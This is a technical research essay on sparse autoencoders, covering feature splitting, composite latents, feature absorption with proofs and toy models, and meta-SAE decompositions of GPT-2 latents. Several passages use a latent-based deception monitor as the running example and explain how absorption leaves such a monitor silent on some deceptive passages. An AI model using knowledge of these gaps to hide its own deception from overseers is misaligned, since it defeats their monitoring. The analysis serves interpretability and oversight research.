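Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, applied the example to SAEs. Suppose a model has three colour features and three shape features. An SAE with six latents can represent every coloured shape with two active latents. An SAE with nine can instead use one latent for each combination and activate only one at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use the same case to explain why larger SAEs may contain more composites, and they add that earlier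 work predicted this even for independent features. Even if colour and shape are unrelated, representing a blue square with one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two. The 2026 paper *MetaSAEs* also attributes blending to the usual objective, which has no term that directly penalises a latent for combining several features.

An SAE needs a large dictionary to have a latent for every combination. With $n$ colours and $n$ shapes there are $2n$ properties and $n^2$ combinations, so ten of each gives 20 properties and 100 combinations. A smaller dictionary may still learn the most common combinations.

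Olah describes a difference between the two codes that has nothing to do with SAEs. With a local code, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, using only a weighted sum and a threshold. With a compositional code it can't. The sum for a shape is the weight of its colour plus the weight of its form, so the two wanted shapes have the same combined total as the two unwanted ones:

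$$(b + c) + (w + t) = (b + t) + (w + c)$$

If both sums on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. So a non-additive response to "deception in exams" in a model's later layers would be evidence of a local code.

A linear probe can't show that a feature is atomic. Olah notes that a probe for "red" would succeed even on a local code, by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and red triangles, though he wouldn't say that such a network has a feature for red. A working deception probe therefore shows that deception is detectable in the activations, but not that it is one of the model's atomic features.

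### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so testing Till's argument directly requires data built from features chosen in advance. In a reply to his post, one commenter gave a small example in which the SAE learned no atomic features, but didn't claim that the same would happen in large models. Three weeks later, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) published a more systematic test in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*.

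Anders and colleagues used the smallest possible version of the coloured shapes, with two colours and two shapes. Each input had one colour and one shape. A tiny network first compressed the four feature values into two numbers. It stored the two colours as opposite directions along one line and the two shapes as opposite directions along a perpendicular line. They then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations and compared the latents' directions with those of the four features.

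In one dataset, the colour and the shape in an input always had the same strength, drawn at random between 0 and 1. At one representative training setting, all five SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, which combine a colour with a shape, and only one found any true feature. When the two strengths varied independently in another dataset, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and sparsity penalty tested. When Anders and colleagues made 75% of the inputs contain a colour or a shape alone, more SAEs found the true features, but no training setting made them do so consistently.

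Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the intended features were not the true features of the first dataset. Colour and shape always had equal strength there, so every activation lay on one of the two diagonals. The SAE found the directions along which the data varied, and its training data gave no evidence for the horizontal and vertical axes the experimenters intended. Anders agreed that the SAE "isn't really learning 'composed features'" in that case, and wished he had started with the second dataset.

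Chan explained the second dataset similarly, saying that the principal directions of a filled square are its diagonals. That isn't quite right, because a uniformly filled square has the same variance in every direction. But the L1 penalty is still lower on average for latents along the diagonals. If the colour has strength $a$ and the shape has strength $b$, latents along the true features give an L1 of $a+b$, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals give $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger of $a$ and $b$, which averages 0.94. This 6% reduction was apparently enough, and it didn't require the features' strengths to be correlated.

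On the final dataset, the same sum gives a lower penalty for the true features. A colour alone at strength $a$ has an L1 of $a$ with its own latent and $1.41a$ when two diagonal latents share it. If 75% of inputs are like this, the average L1 is about 0.63 with the true features and 0.77 with the diagonals, so the SAEs that still learned pairs had probably got stuck during training. Till commented that many of the SAEs had failed to reach the best solution even for their own objective, and he suspected that having only two dimensions made them likely to get stuck. So only the second dataset clearly shows the sparsity penalty producing composites from separate features.

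Two colours and two shapes are also an unusual case, because there are as many pairs as features, so the SAE can learn the pairs instead of the features without any extra latents. With three of each, six latents could no longer cover the nine pairs. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features in larger versions, except perhaps those that rarely occur apart, because each pair would be much rarer than its parts. The experiment also doesn't test Till's worry about rare features, since all four features were equally common and the diagonal latents still spanned the whole space.

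One commenter called the diagonal result a success for the SAE, since four rotated directions describe the data as well as the original four. Anders replied that a language model would be a harder case. He didn't know how to get from latents for "the" in three different contexts back to a feature for "the", if there is one.

### One latent per input

Another reply to Till took the logic of splitting to its limit. An SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every possible input. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, that latent has the direction $\mathbf{x}/\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert$ and fires at $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert$. The reconstruction is perfect and L0 is 1. L1 is as low as it can be, too. If latents with decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length one reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, the triangle inequality gives

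$$\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert \le \sum_i f_i$$

so no dictionary of atomic features can do better. Yet this one tells us nothing about the model, because each latent stands for a single input and all the structure the inputs share is gone. Smith credits the same observation to a paper by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. He compares such a catalogue to the number system in Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", in which every number has a name of its own.

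Till doubted that an ordinary encoder could reach this limit. Each latent applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so it fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Such a boundary can separate any one input from the rest if all inputs have the same length, but if their lengths vary, it can't separate an input surrounded by others, and several latents will fire at once. This objection holds for the ReLU encoder but not for a TopK SAE that keeps only one active latent, because the latent pointing in the same direction as the input has the largest value whatever the input's length, and it reconstructs the input exactly.

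No one will train such an SAE, since the number of latents would grow exponentially. The person who raised this limiting case thought sparsity might still produce reasonable results at practical sizes, and preferred an SAE that splits features too much to one that splits them too little. But the limiting case means we can't define atomic features as whatever the sparsest accurate dictionary contains, because with enough latents that dictionary contains no atoms. The composite view therefore needs another explanation of why deception is simpler than deception in exams.

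In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024) propose judging SAEs by description length. They treat an SAE as a way of communicating activations and look for one that is both accurate and concise. On images of handwritten digits, the best dictionary by this measure had latents for sizeable line segments, while dictionaries with latents for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments did worse.

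The coloured shapes show how description length differs from sparsity. If all nine combinations are equally likely, specifying one takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits, the same as specifying a colour and then a shape ($2\log_2 3$ bits). The nine-latent dictionary is sparser, but its messages are no shorter and it has three more directions to describe. Independent features would therefore stay separate, but correlated ones might be combined, because using one latent for a frequent pair shortens the message. By this standard, whether "deception in exams" should have its own latent depends on how much more often deception and exams occur together than chance would predict.

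## Third position: specific latents absorb general ones

Chanin and colleagues call two features a hierarchy when one (the child) occurs only with the other (the parent), but the parent can also occur alone. For example, a labrador is always a dog, and deception in an exam is always deception. The child is a real feature of the model with its own direction, unlike one of Till's composites. Chanin and colleagues argue that an SAE trained on a hierarchy tends to learn a parent latent with gaps, meaning that it sometimes fails to fire when the parent feature is present. These gaps can appear even when the SAE has exactly one latent per feature.

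In their spelling example, the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child is the word "short". Both features are present whenever "short" appears, so an SAE with a separate latent for each would fire both. But if the "short" latent's decoder direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent can stay off for that word. This is feature absorption, in which the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction.

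Chanin and colleagues consider ordinary splitting fairly harmless compared with absorption. If an SAE has one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l, a researcher can label both correctly and use them together. After absorption, the "starts with S" latent still appears to cover every word that starts with S, because its most active examples all fit the label.

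*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a nearly opposite sense, for cases where apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction for fruit. In its model, this collapse is favored only if several children are active at once. With $k$ active children, each with a component of length $\alpha$ that the others don't share, the penalty per active latent has to reach $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, which is infinite when $k = 1$. A monitor for fruit would be unaffected, because the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from the gaps that Chanin and colleagues describe, and this report uses "absorption" only for those gaps.

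### The proof

Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the parent's direction and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the child's, each of length one and at right angles to the other. Both features have strength 1 when present. The parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the child with probability $p_{11}$. The SAE has two latents with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, no biases, and weights that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

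| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\,\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_1$ |
| Child's latent | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches its feature. At $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete.

If only the parent is present, the input is $\mathbf{f}_1$. The parent's latent fires at 1, the child's stays at 0, and the reconstruction is $\mathbf{f}_1$, as it should be. If both are present, the activations are

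$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\,\mathbf{f}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2)\big) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{f}_2\cdot(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2)\big) = 1$$

and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

The child's latent supplies whatever the parent's latent stops contributing. If neither feature is present, both latents output zero. An error would occur only if the child feature appeared without its parent, which never happens in a hierarchy. In that case, the child's latent would add some of the parent's direction where it doesn't belong.

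The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, and only the average sparsity cost changes:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_1 + z_2] = p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

As long as the child ever occurs, more absorption (a larger $\delta$) lowers the sparsity penalty, at a rate proportional to $p_{11}$. In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, so the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The parent feature is present on 25% of inputs, but with full absorption its latent fires on only 20%. The latent's recall is therefore 80% overall and zero on inputs that contain the child, as in the earlier example of the deception latent.

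Some of this saving comes from the loophole that fixed-length decoder directions close, because at full absorption the child's decoder vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. Chanin and colleagues don't work out the fixed-length case, but it is a small change to their sum. The child's latent now has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ when both features are present, so the cost is

$$p_{11}\big(\sqrt{1+\delta^2} + 1 - \delta\big) + p_{10}$$

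With the toy probabilities, the penalty at full absorption is about 0.271. The penalty still falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, but the total reduction is now 0.029 instead of 0.05.

That saves $2-\sqrt{2}$ per joint input, the same as the composite of deception and exams. But the composite needed a third latent for two features, while absorption needs only two, so absorption can occur even in an SAE with no latents to spare.

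The proof is narrower than its heading in the paper ("absorption decreases SAE loss") might suggest. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the proof compares members of a single family of weights, under idealised conditions. It shows that absorption lowers the loss within that family but doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs.

### Why a separate parent and child are unstable

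Dorrell (2026) makes a more general argument in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. The paper analyses an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder directions, in which training can set every activation freely instead of computing it with an encoder. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy, whatever the data.

For a pair of latents, the condition uses the second latent's activations, rescaled by subtracting their average and then dividing by that average, so that an inactive latent has the value $-1$. The range of these rescaled values on inputs where the first latent is off must include $-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions.

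Suppose an SAE has one latent that fires on every dog and another that fires on every labrador. When the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the range is the single value $-1$. The condition requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must point in the same direction. At any other angle, some small change to the SAE would lower the loss. The same reasoning rules out every intermediate $\delta$ in the proof above, because the parent's latent still fires a little on every joint input. At $\delta = 1$, the child's latent fires while the parent's is off, which widens the range, and the condition holds.

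Dorrell reads absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The dog latent becomes a latent for dogs that have no latent of their own. This makes the latents mutually exclusive, which the L1 objective readily allows.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a real SAE has an encoder that limits what it can learn. Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or some 14 million pairs, no latent fired only when another did, so there were no violations. We would expect this if the SAE had absorbed its hierarchies, but an SAE trained on a model without hierarchies would also pass.

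The same SAE violated the condition on text unlike its training data. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired widely, including every time a certain grammatical latent fired. Latents that are mutually exclusive on one kind of text may therefore overlap on another, and a monitor could miss different cases when the subject matter changes.

### What trained toy models do

Chanin and colleagues used the four-feature toy model described above, in which an SAE recovered every feature when all of them fired independently. They then changed feature 1 so that it still fired on 5% of inputs, but only when feature 0, the most common feature, was also firing.

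The SAE still learned the right decoder direction for feature 0, but the latent's encoder now had a negative component along feature 1, so the latent fired when feature 0 was present without feature 1 but not when both were present. The decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 combined the two features. This is the $\delta = 1$ solution from the proof. The latents for the two independent features didn't change, so the hierarchy between features 0 and 1 caused the problem.

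Fixed strengths are unrealistic, so in another run they let the parent's strength vary, with a variance of 0.1. The trained SAE then produced these activations:

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A single latent always adds the two directions in the same proportion, so it can't match a parent feature whose strength varies relative to the child's. The parent's latent makes up the difference by firing weakly.

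We can calculate the amount of absorption, $\delta$, from the table. If decoder directions have length one, an activation of 1.27 for the child's latent means $\sqrt{1+\delta^2} = 1.27$, so $\delta$ is about 0.78. The child's latent therefore contributes 0.78 of the parent's direction regardless of the parent's actual strength, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. That remainder is 0.22 at a strength of 1.00 and 0.12 at 0.90. At 0.75 there is no remainder, so the parent's latent does not activate.

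In a familiar setting, a deception monitor would then register strong deception at about a fifth of its usual level and weaker deception not at all. A lower alarm threshold would catch the strong cases but still miss the weaker ones, and it would cause more false alarms.

### When the child sometimes occurs alone

Few real feature pairs are perfect hierarchies. In another run, feature 1 fired with feature 0 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, and the child's at 1.05. These values correspond to a $\delta$ of about a third, so absorption was weaker but still occurred.

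Absorption now has a cost. When the child occurs alone, its latent brings in some of the parent's direction, which leaves a squared error of about $\delta^2$. If this happens with probability $p_{01}$ and the sparsity penalty has weight $\lambda$, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is roughly

$$-\lambda\,p_{11}\,\delta + p_{01}\,\delta^2$$

which is smallest at $\delta = \lambda\,p_{11}/(2p_{01})$. At 95% co-occurrence, $p_{11}/p_{01}$ is 19, so $\delta$ should be about $9.5\lambda$. A penalty weight of 0.01 would give slight absorption, and a weight several times larger would give a lot.

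Chanin and colleagues report a penalty weight of 0.00003 for their main setup. This estimate gives almost no absorption at that weight, but their SAE absorbed about a third of the parent's direction. Perhaps their software scales the loss differently, or training hadn't reached the best solution. Either way, we shouldn't assume that a few counterexamples to a hierarchy will prevent absorption in a trained SAE.

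### Absorption without an L1 penalty

All these arguments use the L1 penalty, but absorption also appeared in a test without it. Chanin and colleagues tested a batch TopK SAE, which has no L1 term and instead keeps an average of $k$ latents active per input across each batch, on 12 features. The parent fired with probability 0.4, the child with probability 0.6 whenever the parent did, and the other ten independently with probability 0.15. With $k = 2$, the SAE again had a gap in the parent's encoder and a mixed decoder direction for the child.

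An input contains $10 \times 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features on average, so a limit of two latents per input is too low if each feature needs its own. With full absorption, the parent and child share one latent, so the average number of latents needed falls to 1.90 and the SAE can reconstruct more within the same limit. The effect of a larger $k$ is less clear, because the limit of two happens to fall between these averages.

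### Deception in exams, again

Let $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ be the directions for deception and exams, as before. If the latent for deception in exams is a composite, its decoder direction is proportional to $\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}$, and someone who already knows both directions learns nothing new from it. If it is an absorbing latent, its direction is proportional to $\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is another direction the model uses for something specific to cheating in exams, such as crib notes or copied answers. Absorption is therefore consistent with both Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that the model has a finer feature here and the claim in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that the latent's direction is a sum.

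Deception in exams also implies an exam, so it has two parent features. A single latent could absorb both and have the direction $(\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{3}$. When all three features have strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 1.73 instead of 3, and neither general latent fires. Subtracting $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ would leave $\mathbf{c}$, which accounts for a third of the direction's squared length. If $\mathbf{c}$ only had strength 0.5, it would account for 11%, and a researcher might dismiss it as noise. So in practice, the difference between a composite latent and an absorbing one can be a matter of degree.

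A researcher could also make the opposite mistake. If the SAE has no latent for exams, subtracting the known directions from a plain composite will leave $\mathbf{e}$, which will look like something new. Passages about honest exams could settle this, because they should contain $\mathbf{e}$ but not $\mathbf{c}$.

Comparing a latent's encoder with its decoder may also help distinguish absorbing latents from composite ones. A composite latent has to detect two ordinary features occurring together. In the worked example for composites, its encoder direction was $\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}$, with a threshold, which matched its decoder direction. An absorbing latent only has to detect $\mathbf{c}$, so its encoder can leave out the deception direction that its decoder adds. The cosine similarity between the two is then 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest using such mismatches to detect absorption,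 but warn that they may have other causes.

The deception latent should also fail on different passages in the two cases. If the SAE has learned a composite, the deception latent subtracts the exam direction, so it gets weaker as a deceptive passage becomes more about exams, whatever form the deception takes. If the SAE has learned an absorbing latent, the deception latent subtracts $\mathbf{c}$, so it would miss a passage about a student with crib notes but should still fire when a headteacher lies about the exam results.

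### A shared direction and a silent latent

Absorption combines two claims that can be true separately. The claim about decoders is that the narrow latent shares a component with the general one. The claim about encoders is that the general latent doesn't fire when the narrow one does.

In the toy model with varying strengths, the child's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.62 with the parent's direction, but the parent's latent still fired whenever the parent was strong enough. Someone who examined only the decoders would therefore overestimate the damage to the detector.

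A general latent can also be silent for reasons other than absorption. Its threshold may be too high for it to fire on weak cases of deception, or, in a TopK SAE, enough other latents may be more active to keep it out of the top k. In either case the reconstruction lacks the deception direction, whereas in absorption another latent supplies it.

Evidence that narrow latents break down into simpler directions doesn't show that the general latent is silent, and the general latent may be silent for reasons other than absorption. Chanin and colleagues' measure of absorption in language models therefore checks both that the general latent is silent and that a narrow latent contains its direction. The distinction also matters for remedies. Full absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, so one proposal is to force them to share weights.

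The parent's decoder direction may also be inaccurate. Dorrell shows that if an SAE has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal dog direction tilts towards labradors. This tilt resembles a separate problem known as hedging.

### What each account predicts

Subtracting the known atomic directions from a narrow latent should separate composites from the other two accounts, since only a composite leaves almost no remainder. A finer feature and an absorbing latent both leave one, so to tell them apart we need to know whether the general direction is a feature in its own right. If the model uses a single deception direction across many kinds of deception, including kinds without a latent of their own, that favours absorption. If "deception" is only an average of many specific features, there may be no such direction to find.

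If splitting continues however wide the SAE gets, that is only weak evidence against the finer-feature account. On that account splitting should eventually stop, except for curved surfaces, whereas on the composite account it need not. But the L1 objective favours further splitting regardless of what the model represents, as the limiting case of one latent per input showed. Dorrell refines that case by pointing out that inputs in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share a latent. Shi and colleagues describe a simpler case from Makelov and colleagues, whose data came from two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

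A wider SAE has latents for more children, and under absorption the parent's latent stops firing on the inputs where those latents fire. In the toy example, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Five such children that never overlapped would cover every occurrence of the parent, so its latent would never fire. Like the other two accounts, absorption therefore allows a very large SAE to have no working deception latent.

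| | Finer features | Combinations of atomic features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder geometry | Narrow latents lie close together because the model stores similar features close together | Each narrow latent is a sum of atomic directions, many of which recur in other latents | Each child's latent is the parent's direction plus the child's own |
| Remainder after subtracting known atoms | Large, because the narrow direction is itself a basic one | Close to zero | The child's own direction |
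| Firing of the general latent | Fires throughout in a small SAE; narrow latents replace it in a larger one | Weakens as the other feature in the combination gets stronger, and can stop | Weak or silent on children that have their own latents, normal elsewhere |
| Effect of greater width | Finer latents until every feature has one | Longer and rarer combinations | More children with their own latents, and so more gaps in the parent's |

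## Can split latents be written as sparse sums of simpler directions?

Subtracting the atomic directions from a narrow latent requires a list of atomic directions, which nobody has. Heimersheim suggests using other directions that an SAE has already found as a substitute, and testing whether a split latent's decoder direction can be rebuilt from a few of them.

### The test as a procedure

Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the latent's decoder direction, with length one, and let $\mathbf{a}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{a}_M$ be the candidate directions, or atoms. For each $k$, we look for the set $S$ of at most $k$ atoms, and the weights on them, that leave the smallest error:

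$$E_k = \min_{|S| \le k,\ \alpha_j \ge 0} \Big\lVert \mathbf{w} - \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{a}_j \Big\rVert^2$$

The variance explained is $1 - E_k$, and we plot it as $k$ grows.

Trying every set is impractical, since 2,304 atoms give over a trillion sets of four. A standard shortcut, matching pursuit, picks the atom that lines up best with $\mathbf{w}$, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a variant of it on activations, keeping a trained SAE's decoder as the dictionary and ignoring its encoder. The method can also be applied to decoder directions, because they are vectors in the same space as the activations.

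The weights should be non-negative. Latents never take negative values, so a composite that the sparsity penalty creates is a sum of features that occur together. If negative weights were allowed, a fit might express physics as science minus biology, and it would have twice as many ways to match $\mathbf{w}$ by chance.

The test would give these results for some idealised latents if all the basic directions were at right angles. As before, $\mathbf{d}$ is deception, $\mathbf{e}$ is exams and $\mathbf{c}$ is something specific to cheating in exams.

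| Narrow latent | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite of two atoms, $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Composite of three atoms | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Absorbing latent $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$, with $\mathbf{c}$ in the dictionary | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Absorbing latent $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$, with $\mathbf{c}$ missing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
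| Finer feature from a large family with pairwise cosine 0.5, with the family's average in the dictionary | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the dictionary contains $\mathbf{c}$, an absorbing latent gives the same curve as a composite of two atoms. A perfect fit therefore shows only that the dictionary contains all the directions needed to reconstruct the latent.

The bottom row needs some explanation. Suppose the model has a large family of similar features, any two of which have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. We can write each one as

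$$\mathbf{w}_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,\mathbf{m} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is the direction of the family's average and the $\mathbf{u}_i$ are at right angles to it and to one another. The single atom $\mathbf{m}$ then explains a share $\rho$ of every member, even if the model never uses $\mathbf{m}$ for anything. Two composites that share $\mathbf{d}$ also have a cosine of 0.5. So a fit that stops at 50% could come from an absorbing latent or from a family of neighbouring features, and we can't tell which from the curve.

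### Where the atoms come from

The most convenient dictionary is the rest of the same SAE, but it contains many latents that are related to the target latent without being components of it. In a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, the Einstein latent has cosine similarities of about 0.5 with latents for the word "physics", for famous scientists and philosophers, and for Edison. Edison has a lot in common with Einstein, but the Edison latent isn't a simpler component of the Einstein latent.

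A smaller SAE trained on the same activations contains fewer narrow latents. In one with 3,072 latents, the closest matches to the Einstein latent include science, prominent figures and Germany, which look more like components. But if the finer-feature account is right, the latents of a small SAE are averages of features, like $\mathbf{m}$ above, and using them as atoms assumes what the decomposition is meant to test. Whichever account is right, these latents may also mix features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes parts of correlated features together. If deception and exams are correlated, the "deception" latent of a small SAE may already contain some of the exam direction.

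The remaining option is to train a meta-SAE, which learns the atoms from the decoder directions themselves. This gives the best fit because the atoms are trained to fit those directions. However, a meta-latent fires on decoder directions, not on text, so we can't check whether it was silent on a passage about cheating, as we can with a latent from an ordinary SAE.

### What random directions would score

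A sparse fit uses the atoms that best match a latent, so it will explain part of the latent even if the atoms are meaningless. I estimate that the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space would explain about 5% of another random direction.

The figure rises quickly if the directions occupy fewer dimensions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and decoder directions tend to favor those same directions. If they mostly occupied 100 dimensions, four random atoms from those dimensions would explain about a third. Heimersheim therefore plotted GPT-2 decoder directions alongside two baselines: random directions, and random directions with the same covariance as typical activations, which are the fairer comparison.

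*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on satellite data with 1,024 random, frozen decoder directions, so training could change only which ones were used. With 16 active per pixel, these directions explained 78% of the variance, compared with 70% for the top 16 principal components. Learned directions explained 97%. Someone who saw only the 78% might have mistaken the random directions for real structure.

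A learned dictionary needs a stricter control because it can adapt to whatever it trains on. We should train a second meta-SAE on random directions with the same covariance as the real latent directions, and score both meta-SAEs on held-out directions. Neither control rules out the main rival explanation, which is that the latents form families of similar features.

### Moving latents from one SAE to another

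Leask and colleagues first tested whether a larger SAE's latents contain information that a smaller SAE lacks. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. If an inserted latent lowers the reconstruction error, it adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

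Testing every combination would take too long, so decoder directions serve as a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Inserting latents below this threshold into the smaller SAE tended to lower the error, while inserting those above it tended to raise it. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so retraining alone rarely makes a latent look novel. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement, but they used a stricter criterion. The best threshold was 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

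The SAE with 1,536 latents contained both kinds, and 657 of its latents were novel, meaning they had no close match in the SAE with 768. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement and the swaps must account for the rest. Pure composites would carry no new information, so swapping them in should mainly reduce the number of active latents. The swaps almost always reduced that number, but together they also reduced the error, so some split latents probably carry detail that the general latent missed. The split latents may also have been less affected by the shrinkage that a sparsity penalty can cause.

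Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, which splitting alone wouldn't produce. If "deception in exams" were just a narrower kind of deception, we would expect it to match only the smaller SAE's deception latent. Leask and colleagues took the multiple matches as a sign that latents from the smaller SAE had combined.

The threshold probably hides many such cases. An equal composite of two atoms has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which barely passes. An equal composite of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. A 2:1 mixture has a cosine of 0.89 with one atom and 0.45 with the other, so it looks like ordinary splitting. At Gemma's threshold of 0.4, equal composites of up to six atoms would pass.

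### Breaking latents into meta-latents

To look for combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

They then replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of about the same size and retrained the encoder. The fit got only slightly worse. So the meta-latents' directions are close to those a small SAE learns from the activations, and we could run Heimersheim's test with a smaller SAE as the dictionary and expect about the same score.

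Meta-latents may have similar directions to the latents of a small SAE, but the two sets imply different relationships among the larger SAE's latents. In 2024, the same group built two networks of these latents. The first linked two latents if they shared a meta-latent, and the second linked them if both were close to the same latent of a small SAE. Only about 29% of the links coincided. I'd expect more overlap if both dictionaries were picking out the model's own atoms.

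In a test of whether the decompositions made sense, the language model GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers described random latents, so knowing the general topic was often enough, and a meta-SAE that only sorted latents into topics would also do well. Telling similar latents apart, such as those for Einstein and Edison, would have been a harder test.

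In a 2024 experiment, the group trained a single meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had one active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, the "talk" latent had split into seven. All the ones the group listed kept the talking meta-latent, and most added others, such as those for verbs used as nouns, verbs at the start of a sentence, or "let's". Till's account predicts this pattern, but the group suspected that the meta-SAE's training data had helped produce it. A general latent that appears in several of the eight SAEs contributes several nearly identical directions, so training strongly favors giving it its own meta-latent.

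### Einstein and Tokyo

The best-known decomposition is of the Einstein latent. Its meta-latents cover science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German names and words, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. These are plausible, though none covers relativity. Other decompositions are odder. For example, a latent for the Android operating system decomposes into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

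In 2024 the group published the strengths of Einstein's six meta-latents, which range from 0.31 for science to 0.19 for the capital E. If their directions are roughly at right angles, the squares of the strengths add up to the variance explained:

$$0.31^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.21^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.19^2 \approx 0.37$$

So nearly two thirds of the Einstein direction is something else, possibly a feature for Einstein himself or more components that the meta-SAE was too small to include.

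The group also tested whether meta-latents could be used to change GPT-2 small's predictions about cities. The SAE had one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. When they switched the Tokyo latent off and the Paris latent on, the model put Tokyo in France and in Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. They then edited the Tokyo direction itself by removing its meta-latents for cities, Japan and names starting with T, and adding one for Romance-language words. After this edit, the model favored French and the euro but still put Tokyo in Japan and in Asia.

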